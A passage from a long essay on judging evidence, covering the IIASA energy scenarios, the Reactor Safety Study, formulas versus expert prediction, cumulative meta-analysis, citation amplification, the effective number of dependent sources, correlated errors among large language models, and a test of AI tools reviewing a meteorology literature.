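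The team also had an answer to the point about the hand calculator: "There is nothing easier than a solved problem." Copying the ceiling on coal is easy once somebody has worked it out. To work it out, the team had to get experts' estimates of how much coal Western Europe could mine, then consider how much other regions would be willing to export and how much the harbours could handle. If these limits were so tight that they determined the answer, the team argued, that was an important finding about the world's energy options. The team also said that everyone who used this type of model knew it could flip from one reactor to another. The narrow gap in cost reflected a real expectation that conventional reactors could not rely on the world's uranium for much longer than 2020 or 2030.

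Häfele and Rogner's best point was that Keepin's change to the coal limit was not minor. His 7 percent figure compared total coal over the whole 50 years, but by 2030 he had raised the annual limit from 2,000 to 2,788 gigawatt-years, or almost 40 percent. When Häfele and Rogner put a 16 percent rise in nuclear costs and a true 7 percent rise in the coal limit into MESSAGE, the results still included nuclear power.

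But the rerun cut average nuclear generation in 2030 from 491 gigawatts to 160, and output from breeders from 301 gigawatts to 37. Keepin had overstated his result, but the rebuttal's own figures show that a modest change in cost removed two-thirds of the nuclear power and almost 90% of the breeder output. Actual costs were already changing by more than this. By 1982, Keepin noted, electricity from both coal and nuclear stations cost more than twice what the study assumed, and the cost of nuclear plants was rising faster than that of coal plants in most countries.

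The argument about consistency is sound but limited. Any plan for the world's energy has to add up, and checking that by hand would be tedious. But as Wynne points out, checking that supply equals demand does not verify the assumptions behind either figure.

### Where the authority came from

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science, had worked with Keepin and wrote his paper as a companion to Keepin's, so it is not an independent second opinion. He became involved because of the reaction at IIASA, where people told Keepin that he had laboriously discovered what everybody in the field already knew, that the models did very little. Wynne went back to the study's statements to outsiders and found that they described the models quite differently.

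The main disagreement was about the loop between the models. In an iterative model, a fixed rule uses each round of output to correct the next round of input. An analyst who merely re-runs a model changes the inputs after seeing something they dislike in the output. Wynne argues that the IIASA team merely re-ran its models, while its publications suggested that the process was iterative. The team admitted in the main report that the link from IMPACT back to demand existed only "in theory", but summaries elsewhere described repeated passes through the whole set of models. Häfele and Rogner said that they had never claimed the loop was formally closed, and that the judgements the team made between runs were "a virtue, not a vice". In 1983 the IIASA group published a new diagram of the process, in which people did most of the iterating and the models played a minor part.

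Wynne distinguishes two ways for scientists to claim authority with the public, which correspond roughly to mechanical objectivity and trained judgement. Scientists who rely on explicit methods must let others inspect those methods, and those who rely on craft need a track record. In Wynne's view, IIASA wanted both kinds of authority for its study without meeting either requirement. It presented the study's conclusions to policymakers as the product of a systematic analysis, then appealed to craft when somebody tested the analysis.

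In the version published the next year, *The institutional context of science, models, and policy*, Wynne (1984) calls the models "symbolic vehicles for gaining authority". He accepts that using models this way can be legitimate, but thinks it gives outsiders the right to examine how the modellers worked as well as what they produced. He has some evidence that the study impressed people. A member of the US Congress praised it as "an elegant and coherent system solution to a global problem". But nobody tested how much of the effect was due to the models, and a report by 140 scientists from 20 countries might have impressed people about as much without them.

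The argument continued in the journal *Policy Sciences*. In *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios*, Keepin (1984) concluded that the study's findings rested on opinion despite "the appearance of analytical rigor". The journal also printed a version of the rebuttal under the same title with a question mark added.

### How the scenarios turned out

The projections may still have been good, since opinions that pass through a computer unchanged can be right. Leo Schrattenholzer, who had been a member of the original team, checked them a decade later in *The IIASA Scenarios of 1981 Compared with the IEW Results of 1992* (1992). He found that the low scenario had closely followed the world's actual energy use up to 1990, while the high scenario was clearly too high. For later years, he could only compare the old projections with newer ones from a regular poll of energy analysts.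 The low scenario was well within the range of these for most fuels, but its figure for nuclear power in 2020 was at least three times the poll's median.

The low scenario's regional figures for 2020 add up to about 13.4 billion tonnes of oil equivalent, close to the 13.3 billion or so that BP's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2021) reported as actual consumption. The match was partly luck, because developing countries, above all China, used about 50% more than the scenario projected, while the former Soviet bloc used far less. The scenario was much further off on nuclear power, which it projected would supply 5.17 terawatts of primary energy by 2030. The world's reactors now supply about 1 terawatt, and only a handful of breeders are running.

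So the study did well on total energy use, which depends mostly on the demand side that Keepin had left alone. It did worst on nuclear power, where he had found that the conclusion depended on a 2 percent difference in cost. The scenario team did not heed the results of a cruder model from the same programme, which fitted curves to the historical rise and fall of each fuel. Those results had suggested that nuclear power was growing faster than any precedent supported.

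Critics of the IIASA approach could also be badly wrong. Schrattenholzer examined projections by one group of critics, Goldemberg and colleagues. Their base case for 2020 was 7.9 billion tonnes, a figure the world had already passed by 1990. He adds, fairly, that they were describing a future they thought desirable rather than predicting one.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The IIASA team studied things that people could eventually count, but in 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission set out to estimate the risk of accidents so rare that hardly any had happened. Its Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400, built up its estimate from the parts of a reactor. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A *fault tree* starts with a system failure and traces it back to the pumps, valves and human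 mistakes that could cause it. The analysts estimated a probability for each part and combined them.

Combining the failure probabilities of individual parts is hard because one event can disable several parts at once. If each of two pumps fails once in a thousand attempts, both will fail together once in a million only if the failures are independent. The possibility of a fire burning through the cables to both pumps makes the true figure far higher. Engineers call these common cause failures, and there was little data on them at the time. According to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official named Hanauer had wondered before the study, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

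The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over as regulator, published the final version in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC called the study "a soundly based and impressive work" and said that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. After complaints from Congress, particularly about the study's Executive Summary, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. The group's seven members held a wide range of views on nuclear safety.

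Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities in the study they were reviewing were too high or too low. Some assumptions, such as giving operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, pushed the probabilities up, while others, such as a weak treatment of common cause failures, pushed them down. The group felt sure, however, that the study had "greatly understated" its margins of error. According to The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis answered "That's exactly right" when a television interviewer asked whether this meant the findings might be right but there was no way of measuring it.

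*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier critiques by the electricity industry's research institute, judged that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13 and that it had probably overestimated the risk by a factor of 12. The industry had an obvious interest in the claim that the risk was overestimated, but the claim about the error bars reflected poorly on the study.

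Lewis and colleagues thought fault trees and event trees were the best tools available wherever there was enough data, and recommended that the NRC use them more. Their harshest criticism was of the presentation. They found the report so "inscrutable" that reviewers could not follow a calculation through it. The Executive Summary, by far the most widely read part, did not adequately convey the uncertainties or the possible consequences of an accident. Lewis later told the commission that this section wasn't really a summary, and that its purpose had been to assure the public that reactors were safe.

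In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the Executive Summary and stated that it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, in a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Its staff could still use the method to compare designs. Ten weeks later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study was evidently much better at identifying sources of risk than at producing an overall figure that could reassure people. When the NRC drafted a successor in 1989, it arranged a peer review.

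### When simple formulas beat experts

Psychologists have studied a more modest use of formal methods since the 1950s. A clinician can predict how a patient will do by mentally weighing test scores, a case history and perhaps an interview, or a clerk can put some of the same information into a formula. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the two methods on questions such as who would complete a training course or break parole. The formula predicted at least as well as the clinician in all but one study.

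A study by Lewis Goldberg, *Diagnosticians vs. Diagnostic Signs* (1965), shows how simple the formula can be. Goldberg gave 29 judges, some of them experienced clinical psychologists and some trainees, the personality test profiles of 861 patients and asked them to tell psychosis from neurosis. The judges were right 62 percent of the time on average, and the best of them reached 67 percent. A rule that added three of the test scores, subtracted two others and compared the result with a cut-off was right 70 percent of the time. (The "right" answer was the patient's official diagnosis, which was itself somebody's judgement.)

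In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and the expert in 6 to 16 percent, and the two were roughly level in the rest. Experience did not help the experts much, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person. Kuncel and colleagues found a bigger gap in hiring, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013). Predictions of job performance correlated with actual performance at 0.44 when a formula combined the information and at 0.28 when experts did.

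An average advantage of 10 percent, with ties in about half of the studies, is modest. The usual case for formulas is that they are cheap and at least as good as experts. Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. The formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, as he nearly always does, but the expert learns that he has just broken his leg. In practice, experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to find too many such exceptions, and often make the predictions worse.

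In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes partly explained why such crude sums work. In one of his examples, 80 judges predicted the grades of 90 graduate students in psychology from ten pieces of information. Their predictions correlated with the real grades at 0.33 on average. A formula that gave the ten items equal weight reached 0.60. Even formulas with random weights averaged 0.51, so long as each item counted in the right direction. The judges knew what to look for, but unlike a formula, they didn't apply that knowledge consistently from one student to the next.

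### Clot-dissolving drugs

A case from medicine had higher stakes, and the experts' opinions are on record year by year. Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery supplying the heart, and from 1959 researchers ran trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots. Most of the trials were small, and few had clear results. To a doctor reading them one at a time, the results seemed to conflict, and the drug could also cause dangerous bleeding.

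In 1992 a team including Elliott Antman, Joseph Lau and Thomas Chalmers reanalyzed these trials using *cumulative meta-analysis*. An ordinary meta-analysis pools the results of all the trials, giving more weight to the larger ones. The cumulative version repeats the pooling each time a new trial appears, which shows what the combined evidence was at any date. *Cumulative Meta-Analysis of Therapeutic Trials for Myocardial Infarction* reported that the benefit of streptokinase was already clear by 1973. Eight trials with a total of 2,432 patients had by then shown 26 percent lower odds of death with the drug, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 8 to 41 percent. Researchers then ran another 25 trials on 34,542 more patients. The estimate barely changed, though the interval became much narrower.

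The companion paper by Antman, Lau and colleagues, *A Comparison of Results of Meta-analyses of Randomized Control Trials and Recommendations of Clinical Experts* (1992), compared this record with the advice in textbooks and review articles. Most did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs for routine use until more than a decade after the pooled trials had shown a benefit, and some did not mention the treatment at all. Many experts also kept recommending lidocaine to prevent dangerous heart rhythms, although the pooled trials showed no reduction in deaths and a trend towards harm.

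The method looks somewhat better in hindsight than it would have at the time. Nobody had pooled the trials in 1973, and a doctor then couldn't have known that the next 25 would give similar results. Testing for a benefit after every new trial also makes it more likely that one will appear by chance.

The case of intravenous magnesium showed that this worry was justified. *Effects of Intravenous Magnesium in Suspected Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Teo et al., 1991) pooled seven small trials of magnesium for heart attack, covering 1,301 patients, and found that it cut the odds of death by 55 percent. That appeared to be a stronger result than the one for streptokinase. Then ISIS-4, a trial reported in 1995, tested magnesium on about half of its 58,050 patients. Of those given magnesium, 7.6 percent died, compared with 7.2 percent of those who went without. The most likely explanation is that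 small trials with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the pool contained mainly trials that had favored magnesium by chance.

### What separated the cases

The simpler methods succeeded. Goldberg's rule would fit on an index card, while the IIASA models needed thousands of inputs. Expert backing doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures, since IIASA had plenty of it and streptokinase had rather little.

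One difference is whether an outsider could check the inputs. The streptokinase analysis was based on counts of patients who lived or died, which anyone could look up in the original trial reports. *Energy in a Finite World* described some of its key inputs as "guesstimates", and Keepin found almost no account of how the team had arrived at them. Häfele and Rogner insisted that years of research lay behind the numbers, and they may well have been right, but a reader could not tell a careful estimate from a careless one. WASH-1400 falls in between, with decent records for ordinary valves and pumps but very little for the rare combinations of failures that mattered most.

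The cases also differ in how much the answer depended on details that nobody could defend. Dawes could pick the weights at random and still beat the judges. In the IIASA projections, changing the cost of one technology by a few percent decided whether the world built breeders. A projection that depends on a 2 percent difference in cost looks the same on the page as one that would hold if every cost doubled, so somebody has to change the inputs to find out how fragile the result is. AI summaries need the same kind of testing, and some of the checks that suit them are as simple as Keepin's.

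Outcomes matter most and are the hardest to obtain. Meehl could conclude that formulas beat clinicians because, within a few years, large numbers of students had graduated or dropped out and large numbers of parolees had reoffended or stayed out of trouble. The magnesium analysis was wrong despite its checkable inputs and respectable method, but a big enough trial, ISIS-4, exposed the mistake four years later. Governments that took the 1981 nuclear projections at face value would have waited decades for a correction, by which time the power stations would have been built. No one can run a trial like ISIS-4 on AI systems that don't exist yet.

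## When many sources agree, how much support is that?

When no trial can settle a claim, readers often count the sources that support it. Counting made sense for streptokinase because each new trial had its own patients, so a fluke in one trial didn't make the same fluke more likely in the next. A review article that repeats a trial's result adds no new patients, so counting the trial and the review as two sources counts the same patients twice.

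### A belief about a muscle disease

In inclusion body myositis, the muscles slowly waste away. By 2007, at least 200 journal articles had stated that β amyloid, a protein better known for damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also played a part in this disease. On this view, patients' muscle fibres produce the protein, which then injures them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) investigated how so many authors had come to believe this. He collected every English-language paper in PubMed, the main index of medical research, that discussed whether the protein and its precursors are abnormally present in these patients' muscle, and recorded which papers each one cited on the point. This gave him a network of 242 papers and 675 citations.

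Greenberg ranked the papers by the pattern of citations between them, much as a search engine ranks web pages. The top ten all supported the claim, but only four of them reported data from patients' muscle. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably described mostly the same data. None of the four gave a proper count of how many muscle fibres contained the protein.

Six other papers had data that weakened the claim. Three independent laboratories had examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, in biopsies that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two more of the six papers, from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, reported that related molecules also appeared in the regenerating muscle of patients with quite different diseases.

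The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the 214 citations to these ten papers. Greenberg calls this *citation bias*, the systematic neglect of papers whose content conflicts with a claim. He found no paper that criticised the contrary studies, so the citation record gives no sign that authors left them out because they were worse. The laboratory never cited one of its own contrary papers again, although it made 104 citations to other data on the subject.

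*Amplification* occurs when a claim appears to gain support because papers cite works that contain no data on it. Greenberg measured it with citation paths, chains of citations leading from one paper to another. If paper A cites B and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C by way of B. A new paper that cites a well-connected review adds a path for every chain that already leads from the review, so paths multiply much faster than citations. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 paths for the critical view.

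Four review articles by a single research group carried 95 percent of all the paths. Some of that concentration is expected, because well-connected papers carry a large share of the paths in any network, but four other papers chosen at random carried only 8 percent. The reviews contained no new data on the claim.

Some citations also changed what the cited paper had claimed. One early paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it and stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage to the fibres, though nobody had done an experiment in between to establish this. Greenberg uses the term *citation transmutation* for turning a hypothesis into a fact through citation alone. In another case, three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the protein in three of its five patients and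 only a few affected fibres in the other two.

Greenberg's results concern how much support a reader could infer from the number of papers, not whether the claim was true. A reader in 2007 who found 200 articles in agreement was mostly looking at one laboratory's results and other people's trust in them. Greenberg classified most of the statements himself, though a colleague checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with primary data.

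### Is this a special case?

Greenberg picked one claim in one small field, and he may have picked it because it looked suspicious. In *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025) used the same approach on two much better-known statistics, that irrigated farming produces 40 percent of the world's crops and that it takes 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. They compiled 3,693 documents from 1966 to 2024 that stated one of the figures or were cited for it.

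Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited for the figures contained original data. About 80 percent of the citation paths behind the crop figure, and 60 percent of those behind the water figure, ended in a document with no original data. In about half of these cases, the final document did not contain the number either. Authors cited a 2014 United Nations report for the 40 percent figure at least six times, but the report does not contain it. The most cited source with data is a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. It covers irrigated grain in 47 countries, none in Europe or the Americas, and has mostly carried the same values forward since 1995.

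Puy and colleagues then recalculated both figures from the available data and models. For wheat and maize, the irrigated share ranged from 18 to 50 percent, and was below 40 in four-fifths of their simulations. The share of water ranged from 45 to 90 percent, but 95 percent of the simulations fell between 70 and 85. So the water figure may well be about right, or somewhat low, even though most of the citations behind it don't lead to supporting evidence. An amplified claim can still be true, but the number of papers repeating it is a poor guide to how well anyone has tested it.

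Citation errors in this literature turned a hedged statement into a firm one in about 9 percent of the paths and did the reverse in about 8 percent.

A study of diet and heart disease shows more clearly how agreement among reviews can rest on a single trial. Before 1984, four randomised trials had tested whether changing the fat in people's diets helped those who already had heart disease. The Oslo trial supported the idea and the other three did not. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* (Leng, 2018) examined 62 reviews that discussed the trials. The other three trials received 64 citations between them, against 57 for Oslo, so someone who read widely would have met the contrary evidence. But 23 of the 28 reviews that favoured the diets cited only the Oslo trial, and someone could have read all 23 without learning of the others.

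Even a published rebuttal can add to a claim's apparent support. The Hawthorne effect is the idea that people change their behaviour because they know they are being studied. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, looked up 613 articles that cited one of three well-known critiques of it. Of these, 468 treated the effect as real, and 404 of those cited the critique as if it supported the effect. Only 40 were critical of it. Readers whom the critiques convinced may have stopped writing about the effect, as people who doubt shutdown resistance tend to work on something else. Software that searches the literature will find the 468 articles but not the doubts of readers who stopped writing. A ranking that rewards frequently cited papers, like OpenScholar's, would tend to favour claims that a field already repeats.

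### Do readers notice repetition?

Amplification would do little harm if readers discounted repeated claims. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested this in *The Illusion of Consensus* with invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group of 80 people read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert. Another 80 read four that all cited the same expert, and a comparison group read one optimistic article. Everyone also read one pessimistic article, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that the economy would keep improving.

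People who had read about four experts were 15 points more confident than the comparison group, and people who had read about one expert four times were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference could easily be chance. Missing the repetition doesn't explain this result, because most people could pick out afterwards which experts the articles had cited. A second experiment used student essays about a Swedish tax policy, all built from the same six facts, and gave nearly the same result, with increases of 12 and 11 points.

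In a further experiment, the researchers asked people beforehand whether articles with different sources would be more believable than articles that shared one, and half said yes. Among these people, different sources raised confidence by 20 points and a shared source raised it by 14. Yousif and colleagues treat these increases as equal because the difference was not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real difference of 6 points.

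The result disappeared when the articles were about whether a bear had been on a school campus. Four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, while four articles quoting one witness raised it by only 4. People evidently can discount repetition when they understand where the information came from. It is harder to judge how much to discount repeated forecasts about the economy. Four journalists might all quote the same economist because she is the best, and four different economists might all rely on the same government statistics. A reader who thought of both possibilities would have some reason to treat the two sets of articles alike. Claims about future AI systems resemble forecasts about Japan's economy much more than they resemble bear sightings.

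Later studies have given mixed results. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, from a collection of student projects, as a failure. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, suspected that four articles were too few for the difference to show. They showed people up to ten social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, quoting either a new expert each time or the same one. Confidence rose about equally at first, then levelled off for people who kept seeing the same expert but kept rising for those who saw new ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, showed the same pattern.

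So people do discount repetition somewhat, but not reliably. Connor Desai and colleagues describe another recent study in which only 23 percent of participants consistently preferred independent sources. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* reports an experiment in which the illusion shrank once people learned how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. AI summaries usually list citations without that information, and five citations are too few to make the repetition obvious.

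### The effective number of sources

In one simple case, we can calculate exactly how much a careful reader should discount repetition. Suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, and each estimate is the true value plus an error. The errors average zero and have the same variance σ², which measures how far off a source typically is. The errors of any two sources have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the sources err independently, and at ρ = 1 they all make the same error.

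The natural way to combine the estimates is to average them. The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus a term for every ordered pair of sources. There are *n* sources and *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so the errors add up to a total with variance

*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ².

Averaging divides the total by *n*, which divides its variance by *n*². The variance of the average is therefore

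σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*.

With *m* independent sources, the variance of the average would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of sources*, the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the dependent ones:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. With a correlation of 0.2 they count as 20/4.8, or about 4.2. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never reaches it:

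| Number of sources | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

The limit exists because each source's error has a part that all the sources share and a part of its own. Averaging shrinks the individual parts, since some make an estimate too high and others too low. The shared part, with variance ρσ², stays the same however many estimates are averaged.

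Survey statisticians use the same formula when they interview several people from one neighbourhood, whose answers tend to be alike. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) developed a more general version for decision makers who consult several experts, with particular attention to jointly normal errors. They found that the upper limits on the precision and value of the experts' information "tend to be remarkably low".

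The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, which is rarely true of a real literature. It also applies to numerical estimates rather than to verdicts such as "systems will resist shutdown". Using it requires a value for ρ, the correlation between the sources' errors rather than their answers. Two accurate thermometers give similar readings even if their errors are unrelated. Measuring ρ requires knowing the correct answers, and nobody knows them for contested claims. Any value of ρ for the literature on AI risk is therefore a guess, though it is unlikely to be close to zero because the authors share many of their arguments.

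An average correlation can also hide which papers rely on which. Suppose ten of twenty papers repeat one laboratory's result, so their errors are identical, while the other ten are independent of them and of each other. The average correlation over all pairs is 0.24, and a plain average of the twenty papers is worth 3.6 independent sources. But a reader who knows which ten are copies can count them as one and give the other ten full weight, for a total of 11 independent sources. Tracing who relied on whom, as Greenberg did, is therefore more useful than giving every paper the same reduced weight.

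### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

A cautious adviser might ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the shutdown question and feel reassured when all three give the same answer. The more often the models make the same mistakes, the less reassuring their agreement should be. Researchers can measure how often this happens by using questions with known answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option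 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

Several groups have used such data to calculate an effective number. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could raise that number to only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed on some items, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings. *SynthAVE* (2026) obtained a similar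 figure for labelling products in online shops, where 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to 2.6 independent ones.

Newer and stronger models do not seem to be more independent of one another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on judging which of two answers to a prompt was better. Ten judges built from five small, freely available models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they counted as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right over 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as 1.4.

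One innocent explanation is that good models fail only on the hardest questions, where anyone would fail. Hossain and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by using small models' mistakes to measure it. The correlation among the leading models hardly changed on one set of questions and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. This doesn't fully rule out the explanation, because different questions may be hard for small models than for large ones.

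*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found more agreement between pairs of 2026 models than between pairs of 2024 models. The newer models were also mostly closed and more powerful, so age may not be the reason.

### Does it help to ask a different company's model?

There is only weak evidence that using models from different developers solves the problem of shared errors. In the product-labelling study, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The lower figure is an improvement, but it still limits the effective number of independent sources to about three. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three models from Google (0.40). *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, a checker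 from another family shared no fewer errors with the first model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. With one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activity, pairs from the same family did so for 9.8 percent of false claims and pairs from different families for 8.9 percent. With another method, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for pairs from the same family.

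Combining models of very different ability made their errors more independent. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small models, and a panel of six leading and five small models counted as 3.8 independent models. But that panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models that counted as 1.4. An effective number measures how much a group adds to one typical member, so a group of weak sources can have a high effective number and still give worse answers.

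None of these studies tested summaries of a contested literature. AI tools might be more independent of one another when summarizing one, because their searches turn up different papers. They might also be less independent, because most questions about future AI systems have no outcome in the training text to correct a shared belief. The nearest evidence comes from forecasting, where *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. Tools that cite different papers may still not be independent, because those papers may all repeat one laboratory's claims, or because the tools may have reached the same conclusion from shared training text and then found different papers to support it.

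### When dependent sources still inform

Agreement between dependent sources usually adds some support for a claim. Suppose an AI tool accepts 90 percent of true claims and 10 percent of false ones. When it accepts a claim, the evidence favours the claim by 9 to 1. If a second tool is equally good and errs independently, both will accept 81 percent of true claims and 1 percent of false ones, so their agreement raises the ratio to 81 to 1.

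Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the chance that two dependent tools both accept a false claim. If each accepts it with probability *q*, the chance is *q*² + ρ*q*(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, that is 5.5 percent. The same calculation for true claims gives 85.5 percent, so both tools are about 15.5 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one. The second tool strengthens the evidence, but by much less than the adviser would suppose.

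In Kohli's data, the nine models' majority vote was right on 72 percent of all items, and on 90.9 percent of the items where all nine agreed. Nine independent models of the same quality would have been right on practically every unanimous item.

Repetition can also be informative, if the person repeating a claim would have been less likely to repeat it if it were false. Imagine that a careful reviewer repeats 90 percent of the true findings she reads and 30 percent of the false ones. She is three times as likely to repeat a finding if it is true, so her repeating it is evidence for it, even though she has collected no data. An author who copies the sentence from her review without checking it adds no further evidence, because he would have copied it whether or not it was true. The articles that cited critiques of the Hawthorne effect as support for it suggest that many authors are more like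 the copyist than the reviewer. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, note that people tend to infer that those who agree with each other are accurate and competent, and that standard theories of crowd wisdom give only limited grounds for this.

Agreement is most valuable between sources that we would expect to err in opposite directions. If the errors of two equally accurate sources have a correlation of −0.5, they are worth four independent sources by the formula. Few pairs of researchers are that opposed, but the principle explains why the two contrary papers from the laboratory that championed β amyloid deserve particular attention, since its members had every reason to hope for a different result. Similarly, a paragraph about shutdown that a convinced sceptic and a convinced believer would both sign is worth more than five papers by believers.

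How much support agreement among AI tools provides also depends on what they agree about. If three tools read the same paper and report the same sample size, they are probably right, because different tools tend to misread numbers in different ways. If all three report that "most researchers agree", they may have picked up the phrase from the same reviews, or broadened the same cautious findings in the same way. Disagreement between tools with so much in common suggests that the answer depends on details of search or wording.

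Agreement among dependent sources occasionally exposes a mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions from a hard multiple-choice test that 37 models had all got wrong. On most of these, the models spread their answers over several options, but on a few, all or nearly all of them chose the same one. Their agreement was a good reason to reread those questions, and the rereading showed that the test was at fault.

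## Do AI summaries claim more than their sources do?

To test whether an AI tool exaggerates agreement, testers need a literature that somebody has already read in full. One small example is the literature on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. In 2025 the meteorologist David Schultz and two co-authors published a review of how each of 102 articles from 1968 to 2023 used the term. Only 18 discussed the plume in any depth, and the other 84 mentioned it in passing. Some authors used the term for a stream of warm, dry air well above the ground, some for the wider weather pattern, and some for both.

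Abdullah Al Kalbani, Schultz and three colleagues then used this review as an answer key to test six AI tools, in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). The tools could not see the review and had to find the articles, classify them and write a synthesis.

### Finding the articles

Five of the tools searched for articles containing the phrase. The deep research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude found 40, 16 and 7 of the 102, respectively. Two coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can operate its browser, also searched. OpenAI's Codex found 42 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 15. Together, the five tools found 57. The best tool missed six of the 18 articles that discussed the plume in depth.

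Access explains much of this. After Al Kalbani signed in to the University of Manchester's library subscriptions, Codex found 82 articles and Claude Code found 79. Signing in also got the agents past some websites that had blocked them, so the test can't separate the effects of subscriptions and blocking. Some obstacles were unrelated to payment. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked Claude Code even from free articles, though it let Codex in. The magazine *Weather* offers its older articles only as scanned images, which a text search can't read. Web of Science, a major database, searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, and returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183.

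The tools missed older articles more often than recent ones. Before the login test, they found 78 percent of the articles published from 2020 onward but only 48 percent of those from 1995 to 2019. A summary built on such a search would lean towards recent opinion, and its readers would have no way to notice.

The comparison is slightly biased against the tools because the 102 articles are the ones that Schultz's team found, which makes human coverage perfect by definition. A second team might have missed some of those articles or found others.

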